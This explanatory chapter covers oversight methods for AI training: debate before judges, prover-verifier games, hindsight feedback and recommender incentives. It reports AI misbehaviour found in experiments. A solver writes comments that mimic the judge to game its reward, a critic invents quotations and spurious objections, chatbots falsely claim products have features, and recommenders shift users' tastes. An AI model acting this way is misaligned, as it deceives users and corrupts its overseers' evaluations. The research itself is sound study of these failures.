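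The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each false claim. Suppose every claim adds 0.3 points for persuasion, whether or not it is true, and each false claim loses *λ* points. A claim with probability *q* of being false then adds 0.3 − *λq* points on average, so a system raises its score by making the claim whenever *q* is below 0.3/*λ*. With a penalty of 1 point, that includes any claim less than 30% likely to be false. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a penalty of 6 points, twenty times what a claim adds for persuasion.

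Penalising the proportion of false claims instead would be easy to exploit. If three of ten claims are false, adding 20 trivial truths lowers the proportion from 30% to 10% without correcting anything.

Either penalty requires checking the claims, and training uses far too many conversations for people to check them all. In the 2025 study, the automatic fact-checker's scores correlated at 0.84 with professionals' scores on a sample of 198 messages, which is good enough to compare averages. As part of a training objective, however, the fact-checker would be as easy to exploit as any other reward model. For example, the system could switch from claims that anyone can check to claims that nobody can, as with the "high-quality materials".

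A penalty of this kind might still remove many errors with little loss of persuasiveness. In the 2026 study, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, even though all the models received the same instruction to provide information.

Accurate claims can still mislead if they all support one side. To discourage that, a developer could test people after the conversation on facts that favour each side, and score the system on whether their answers had improved. Someone would have to decide which facts matter and know the correct answers, and on many political questions people disagree about which facts matter.

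## Persuasion with an opponent: debate before a judge

A campaign's chatbot can leave out every fact that hurts its case, because nobody else takes part in the conversation. If developers trained a second system to change the voter's mind back, it would earn its reward by supplying those facts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in such pairs. Two systems argue over a question, and a human judge, the evaluator, decides which of them said the most useful true things. One side wins exactly when the other loses. The score is still a person's opinion, but the researchers hoped telling the truth would be the easiest way to win.

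### A holiday and a thousand invoices

In the paper's example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended there. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to see why the passport matters once Alice raises it. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer counts as conceding. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, even though a full comparison of destinations would have thousands.

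Following one line of argument can also settle a dispute about material that nobody has time to read. Irving and colleagues show this with a count of prime numbers, and the baker's accounts work the same way. Alice states the total of 1,024 invoices, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then give a total for each half. If her overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and Bob picks a false one. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single invoice, which the baker can check. If Alice's total was right, none of Bob's choices leads to an invoice she has misstated.

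Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for perfect debaters and a judge limited to a polynomial number of steps, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who hears only one side can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because people are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

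The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In the experiment on misleading answers, training could teach a system to be right only if a correct answer earned more reward than an equally persuasive wrong one. An opponent can make that happen by exposing wrong answers. Suppose the baker accepts 80% of unopposed claims, true or false, and a critic talks her out of 60% of the false claims she would have accepted but only 20% of the true ones. She then accepts 64% of true claims and 32% of false ones. But if the critic discredits true claims as often as false ones, she accepts both equally often, and training rewards only persuasiveness.

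### Judges who had not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for the claim. The researchers used hard questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two language models that had read the story each defended one answer for three rounds before a judge who had not read it. A tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, whom the researchers had assigned the wrong answer half the time.

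| What the judge had to go on | Model judges, share correct | Human judges, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single advocate | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by best-of-*n* sampling, in which another model scored up to 16 versions of an argument. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advocates arguing without an opponent did. Debaters were better at defending right answers than wrong ones, and this advantage grew with their skill.

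The comparison with a single advocate depends on how often the advocate is wrong. A judge who always believed an advocate who was right 95% of the time would also be right 95% of the time, which is more accurate than the debate. She would be useless for training, though, because she would reward wrong answers as much as right ones. The model judge was almost this trusting. It believed the single advocate about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research. If the advocate is wrong half the time, such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, so the 54% partly reflects an unusually trusting judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win, in which accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill.

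A more serious limit is that the debaters' only advantage over the judges was having read the story. The judges might have done much worse against debaters who could out-reason them. Khan and colleagues also say that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story.

### When everyone has the same information

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technical developments before non-expert judges. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single advocate left it at about 50%. The 17-point gain is a real improvement, but the two groups ended only 9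 points apart because the debate group happened to start lower. A judge who is right 58% of the time also provides a much weaker training signal than one who is right 88% of the time.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. One likely reason is that a critic can only help a judge who knows less than it does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved a model judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

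### Training on the verdict

The debaters' weights stayed fixed in these experiments, except in the 2024 follow-up. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's verdicts train the system. The judge was a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the system in training was a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It solved mathematics problems, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that called its answer correct. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

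Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own remarks, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. With an opponent, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the votes that the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and held. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop, so the stability would matter more to her than the two-point gain. Some of the stability may have come from slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates and only half of each batch trained the solver.

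The critic did not always argue honestly. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers penalised it for exceeding a limit of 50 to 150 words. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only when the solver lost, and it stopped conceding that solutions were correct. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for most of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic that exploits the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training, and they cite another 2026 experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

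In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) directly compared optimising for persuasion with optimising for truth. Over 20 generations, they evolved the prompts that told debaters how to argue, without changing the models' weights. One version selected prompts that won debates, and the other selected prompts that helped the judge find the right answer. Prompts selected for winning had a gap up to 14% smaller between their accuracy on training questions and on new ones, and they were at least as accurate on new questions.

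The two versions, however, differed in more than their goal. Prompts selected for winning competed with each other, while prompts selected for truth worked in pairs, so competition itself may explain the difference. The question sets were also small, from 3 to 100 questions, which makes it easy to overfit to known answers. In one run, prompts from a family labelled "deception" overtook those labelled "rationality" in the last two generations. This means that winning had started to depend less on honest argument, but it doesn't mean that wrong answers were winning, because a debater can also use deceptive tactics to defend a right answer.

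### Convincing a small checker

A related method changes what the checker learns instead of giving it two sides to compare. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, noticed that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people struggled to check. Their remedy was to train it to convince a much smaller model, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

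1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier rounds.
2. The large model, called the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for an incorrect one that does.
3. The sneaky solutions join the examples for the next verifier, which learns to catch them.

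A solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average gets a reward of −1 in either role. If a solution scores above average, the reward is the verifier's score when the solution's correctness matches the prover's role and minus that score when it doesn't. A wrong but convincing solution that would earn a sneaky prover 0.8 would therefore earn a helpful one −0.8.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's later solutions faster and more accurately, although no people had taken part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility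 tax". People also seemed to miss more of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed.

The method depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not with a ten-thousandth or an equal amount. It also needs the right answer to every training problem, because the answers determine which solutions to reward in each role. Debate needs no answer key during training, which is its main attraction but also makes its failures harder to detect.

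### Blind spots that every judge shares

An opponent can expose an error only if the judge recognises it as one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, heavier in jargon, logically flawed or anchored on an early impression. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

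The opponent's speeches stayed the same in the rewritten debates, so nobody pointed out the jargon or the bad logic, as a trained opponent might have. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). This suggests that exposing the trick could help, though people who already disliked an argument may also have been quicker to find fault with it. On the other hand, the researchers didn't train anything to exploit these people. They kept rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, which is a very mild form of the selection that training applies.

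Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But within each of the four stories the same side always went first, so some of this difference may come from the stories.

Adding judges cancels out individual mistakes but not mistakes the judges share. If each of 101 independent judges has a 55% chance of choosing the right side, the majority is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote also magnifies the effect of a rhetorical trick that works on every judge. If the trick lowers each judge's chance by 8.6 percentage points, to 46.4%, the majority is right only about 23% of the time.

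Model judges make many of the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single model was right 89.55% of the time about whether an answer was correct, and the best jury of three reached 89.61%. Three judges of that quality would reach about 97% if their errors were independent. People may differ in ways that make combining their verdicts more useful. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts after a debate, weighting them by confidence, groups improved from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first added nothing. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, while panels of different models showed the reverse.

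### Arguments too long to follow

Bob could win the dispute over the invoices because he knew which half was false. But Alice could instead hide one mistake in a chain of 1,024 steps, where nobody can locate it. Bob may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but if he has to guess at each halving, his chance of ending at the bad step is 1 in 1,024. Researchers call such a chain an obfuscated argument. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because that would also penalise honest debaters whenever the true answer needs one.

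Theorists have changed the rules of debate to address this kind of problem. In the original scheme, an honest debater may have to take an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who can take exponentially many. In a later design, prover-estimator debate, one side breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other states how probable each one is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees for the worst case instead of the average. The class contains only "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small errors about single steps can't overturn the conclusion. The paper also proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about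 human judgment. The human experiments described here used debates of two or three rounds, so they don't test whether people could judge longer ones.

### Questions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for questions without them. The main worry, described in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, is that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate when answers are hard to verify.

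Moral philosophy is about as hard to verify as any subject. A developer who wanted a system to make progress in it might pay professional philosophers to grade arguments the system writes. Training would then produce arguments that sound right to philosophers. If a very persuasive system settled on a mistaken ethical theory, it might convince its graders, and no later test would reveal the mistake.

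*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) gives some evidence of how debaters behave on subjective questions. The researchers recorded each model's opinion, then described a judge who disagreed and let the model choose a side. Models tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion, but their arguments against it received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which measure a developer should trust, or whether either is related to correctness.

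The best reply to the worry about philosophers is that they have never had an answer key either. They test an argument by publishing it where rivals will look for a hidden premise or a counterexample, and debate would reward a system for doing this with every argument. A philosopher's verdict is better evidence after she has heard the strongest available objection than before. In some cases, developers can also check the procedure by asking philosophers to judge debates about proofs with flaws that the developers know about but the judges don't. They can then penalise any argument that wins approval for a provably false conclusion.

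This reply is a good enough reason to prefer debate to grading one argument at a time. It is a weaker reason to trust the winner, because nobody has optimised a human philosopher against her reviewers over millions of arguments. An opponent can earn a reward for pointing out a mistake that philosophers would then recognise. But if philosophers share a mistaken intuition and would defend it, the debater who attacks it loses, and training makes that objection rarer.

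## Usefulness judged before the consequences are known

A shopper who buys a television on a chatbot's advice usually finds out the same evening whether the advice was good, whereas moral philosophers may never find out whether they graded an argument correctly. If the shopper rates the advice before she buys, her rating is a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. The people who rated the robot hand could have checked their judgment from a second angle, but she can't check hers because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

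### The shopper's two ratings

Suppose she needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. A television with the feature is worth 10 to her, one without it is worth −5 because she would have wasted her money, and buying nothing is worth 0. No television in the shop has the feature. She asks the chatbot whether any does, rates its answer by how well off she expects to be, and rates it again once she knows the outcome.

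| The chatbot's answer | What she does | Rating at once | Rating later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this one has it" | Buys it | 10 | −5 |
| "None of them has it" | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

Training on the immediate ratings selects the false answer, while training on the later ones selects the true answer.

Her immediate rating equals the real value of the outcome plus the error in her forecast. For the false answer, the value is −5 and the error is 15. A system can raise the rating by improving the outcome or by making her forecast more optimistic, and we can't tell which it did from the rating alone. In this shop the chatbot can't offer any outcome better than 0, so it can raise the rating above 0 only by making her forecast too optimistic.

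The chatbot can get a positive score without lying outright. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that the television has the feature, buying it seems worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5. A vague answer that leaves her thinking the chances are even therefore scores 2.5, and she still buys the television.

Some optimism is harmless. If the chatbot praises the colour of a television that the customer would have bought anyway, its rating rises and nothing else changes. If the resolution is printed on the box, the chatbot can't change her forecast much. Immediate ratings are dangerous when the forecast is easy to influence and a decision depends on it.

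### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts make poor forecasts too, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared reviewers' opinions of research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. Of the 43 ideas, all about language models, people had written 19 and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers did not know which ideas came from the system.

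| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas beforehand, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the model's ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

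An idea's score before the experiments was mostly a poor guide to its score afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those with higher excitement scores beforehand tended to get lower ones once reviewers saw the results. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements only after seeing the experiments.

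They had also given credit for planned studies that were never run. Six of the model's proposals included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The planned study was a major reason for one proposal's high excitement score. Leaving out all six proposals didn't change the main result, so these replacements explain only a small part of the gap.

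Si and colleagues did not train a system on these scores. Training one on the first set would reward proposals that sound as if they will work, with no penalty for ambitious promises. The second set would be a better target, although those scores are also opinions, each about a paper of a few pages. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, so the gap may be different in other fields.

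### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Those reviewers had not tried the ideas themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, found that programmers misjudged how much AI tools had helped them even after using the tools for weeks (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). In their trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

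Developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

With experience, the developers corrected their forecast by only four points, even though they had every opportunity to notice the delay. The shopper can check her new television for the feature, but a developer who finishes a task with AI can't check how long it would have taken without it. Becker and colleagues could estimate that only by comparing many randomly assigned tasks. A later rating is better than an immediate one only if the rater can see the consequences by then, and she can't see a saving of time directly.

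The slowdown result is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new developers. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9%.

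METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on its conversations with developers, METR thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

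Developers' forecasts are somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall. Forecasts may help in choosing which tasks to give to AI, even if they overstate the benefit.

People's estimates have also grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People may use AI for many tasks that weren't worth doing before, which would raise their speed more than their usefulness. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding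 agents alone more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, based on the amount of code merged there, but some of his colleagues disagree.

### Showing the evaluator what happens next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what comes of it. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation, so nobody has to wait for the real one. A rating given after the consequences are known or simulated is called hindsight feedback. The rest of the training works as in ordinary RLHF.

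The argument for it separates two effects of the chatbot's words. Let *s* be the state of the world, such as which televisions have the feature, and let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. Let *U*(*s*, *z*) be how well off she ends up, on average, if the world is in state *s* and she acts on *z*. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing the conversation:

- The foresight value is the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) over the states that the shopper herself considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are.
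- The hindsight value is the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) over the states that a world model considers possible, weighted by the probabilities it gives them.

Her state of mind affects both the foresight and hindsight values because it determines what she buys. The foresight value also depends on what she thinks the purchase is worth, which a false "yes" can inflate. The hindsight value removes this second effect, provided that the chatbot's words can't influence the world model. To prevent that influence, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

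They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator has to see. If she compares two conversations after seeing *N* steps of what followed, the later steps can change the difference in value by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − *γ*),

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With *γ* = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for *N* = 0, about 3.1 for *N* = 10 and about 0.05 for *N* = 50. With enough hindsight, her choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see the whole future.

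This theorem covers only errors about what she hasn't seen. It assumes she judges what she has seen correctly apart from random mistakes, but the developers in METR's trial didn't judge their own experience that accurately. It also allows a lot of error when *N* is small. Williams and colleagues' chatbot was rated with hindsight this brief. It learned to encourage risky actions such as smoking, because its simulated users had already enjoyed them when they rated it.

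### Three consultancy chatbots

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer had three options and needed a certain feature. The chatbot was given each option's price and a list of eight features, each marked as present, absent or not specified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customers and the outcomes, and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. The training data included 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice.

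The researchers calculated the customer's true utility separately:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying something without the required feature scored −1.
- Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for a television when a suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

Researchers trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on judgments made straight after the conversation. In the shopping task, the chatbot's customers had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71 on the same scale. Because no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they didn't have.

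A second version learned from judgments made with partial hindsight, in which the evaluator finds out only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchase had the feature. Satisfaction fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. With oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator knows the full outcome, satisfaction and utility matched closely. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate judgments again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

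An average of 0.18 is much better than −0.71, but good advice would have scored well above it. If a feature was equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, at least one of the three options would have had it about 70% of the time, and a perfect adviser would have averaged about 0.7.

Honesty about products seems to have carried over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model only on shopping, then gave it standard tests for hallucination (making up false statements). It averaged 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training on immediate judgments, compared with 0.44 before either.

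They also had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of this model. Each participant had to find a product with a required feature, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, rated the chatbot again, and chose to keep or return the product.

| What the chatbot was trained on | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | True utility | Regret rate |
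|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments with partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same. A company that compared them by users' immediate reactions, as OpenAI did before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, would have found no reason to prefer the honest one.

In the study, people reacted to the two chatbots much as the simulated customers did. But it used only ten shopping scenarios, the chatbots had written their answers in advance, and the purchases were imaginary. The training also used no human ratings. In a separate check on ten scenarios, however, the model that judged the chatbots always preferred the same shop as most people did.

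### What the buyer never finds out

Training with partial hindsight did not penalise one kind of deception. In an example that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costks $770, and the list doesn't specify whether the $584 option C has them. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments claims that C has adjustable racks, and the customer buys it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight says that A is the only suitable option. The customer buys it, gets the racks, and never learns that option B also had them and cost $180 less.

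She scores 0.81 on the researchers' measure, compared with −1 for option C, so the advice is much better. But the evaluator sees an entirely satisfactory purchase and has no reason to mark the chatbot down. Like the developers who didn't know how long their tasks would have taken without AI, she can't see the loss because she has nothing to compare the result with.

People who buy nothing are in a similar position. If the chatbot wrongly says that no television has the feature, the shopper leaves and never finds out. She rates the answer 0 both at first and later, although she missed a purchase worth 10. Training on later ratings will still favour a correct recommendation, since that earns 10, but you can't identify the mistake from any single rating. A simulation can provide oracle hindsight, which would reveal the mistake but isn't available in ordinary life.

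### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes are often too slow or expensive for training. If each research idea takes 103 hours of expert work, comparing 10,000 pairs of different ideas would take about 2 million hours. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to predict how well a new idea will work. Such a reward model would predict results instead of opinions, but a policy could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

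Software can ask people to rate everyday advice again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation email after a conversation about travel, it asks users whether the advice influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them.

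Most of the changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking other sources and reconsidering their options. With eight people and a p-value of 0.045, this is only a hint, but it agrees with the human study of shopping. A trigger such as a booking confirmation also misses people who buy nothing, including anyone a chatbot has wrongly talked out of a trip.

Researchers can also replay events whose outcomes they already know. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), an agent works through past events one simulated day at a time. In one version, it receives a record after each day of what it committed to, what happened and how many false alarms it raised. Replaying is much faster than waiting, and it suits predictions about things the agent can't affect. It can't show what would have happened if the baker had followed different advice, because researchers know only the outcome of what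 she actually did.

### Mistakes in the simulator

A simulation can cover advice that nobody followed, but it's only as good as its model of the world. Outcomes were easy to simulate in Liang and colleagues' study, because a purchase either had the feature or didn't. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A simulator for the baker's second shop would have to predict rents, rivals and customers for a year or more, and nobody has shown that a small model can do that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of simulation may not be enough for long chains of events.

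The simulator would also have to predict how the baker behaves. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable and still leave out what a simulator needs to reproduce that user's behaviour. The paper's method simulates a conversation that has already taken place, compares the simulation with the original to find the gaps, and revises the description. This requires a record of how the user behaved, which is easier to get for a conversation than for the opening of a shop.

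Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator do little damage, because the chatbot's words don't affect them and so it has no incentive to distort them. But a chatbot can still exploit mistakes that it can't change. Suppose a shop has 20 televisions, none with the feature, and the simulator wrongly credits each of them with it 5% of the time. The chance that it is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If its mistakes follow a pattern, such as crediting every television from a certain maker with the feature, training will teach the chatbot to recommend that maker. The simulated shopper will then be delighted with a purchase that leaves the real one 5 points worse off. Gao and colleagues measured this problem in reward models. Because of it, a developer would still need to check some real purchases.

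### Lies that turn out well

Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem of the baker's exaggerated profit forecast, because a system rewarded for outcomes may lie to bring about good ones. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, support judging a business plan by whether the business survives, and medical advice by whether the patient recovers, rather than judging either by how satisfied people are with it. But they point out that this rewards beneficial lies. For example, patients may stick to a treatment more reliably if their adviser exaggerates how well it works.

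Suppose the shop's chatbot is 60% sure that a television has the feature. Buying it is then worth 15 × 0.6 − 5, or 4, on average. The shopper buys only if she is at least 90% sure. If the chatbot tells her 60%, she leaves and the score is 0. If it says "definitely", she buys and the average score is 4. A system trained on later ratings can learn to lie like this by trial and error, without having to plan the lie as the baker's adviser did.

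Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a constraint that the system can't trade for better outcomes. The system could choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but couldn't claim more confidence than it has. They suggest checking this by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities when the same question is asked in different ways. The check would have to work on a system that gets more reward by evading it. A later section covers another approach, in which people approve each step and the system isn't rewarded for what follows.

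A chatbot could also improve its later ratings by changing what the shopper wants. If it convinced her that she never needed 8K resolution, she would be pleased with a television that lacks it. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers can't be persuaded like this, because each customer's requirement stays fixed from the conversation to the final rating. A real shopper's requirements may change, and she would then base her later rating on the new ones.

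## Recommender systems that change the people who rate them

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products that people see online. A system may serve the same user for years, and what it shows her can change what she likes. She is also the system's evaluator, and her clicks and viewing time usually count as her ratings. The system can raise those ratings by finding things she likes or by shifting her tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier because there is more material for them, and others because people who have them click more often or more predictably.

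### Two evenings of videos

Suppose a viewer rates gardening videos 6 and true-crime videos 4. Watching one true-crime video changes her taste, and she then rates true crime 9 and gardening 3. Over two evenings, gardening earns 6 + 6 = 12 and true crime earns 4 + 9 = 13. A system that maximises each evening's rating separately will show her gardening, and her taste will never change. A system that maximises the total will show her true crime, even though she likes it less on the first evening.

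To choose the second plan on purpose, a system has to predict how she will change, as well as know what she likes now. Suppose the first true-crime video changes her taste with probability *q*, and otherwise she goes back to gardening. Showing it then gives an average total of 4 + 9*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 10 + 3*q*, which beats 12 only if *q* is above two thirds. Over ten evenings, showing it gives the higher average total if *q* is above 2/27, or about 7%. A system that adds up its ratings over a longer period can therefore gain by attempting less likely changes.

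Trial and error on many viewers can replace this prediction if the system adds up ratings over a long enough period.

### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a recommender only for the next click, an obvious precaution, can fail to stop it from changing its users. An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A recommender can cause one by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if it exists but the system learns to behave as if it didn't.

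They tested for hidden incentives with a very small game. At each step an agent chooses to "cooperate", which lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, or to "defect", which changes neither. Cooperating is like showing the first true-crime video. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents nearly always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. One reason is that the selection step can favour learners that benefit from their own earlier choices.

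Even without selection, a simple method called Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. An agent that cooperated on the last step gets the bonus now and will probably cooperate again, so it wrongly credits the bonus to its current action instead of the previous one.

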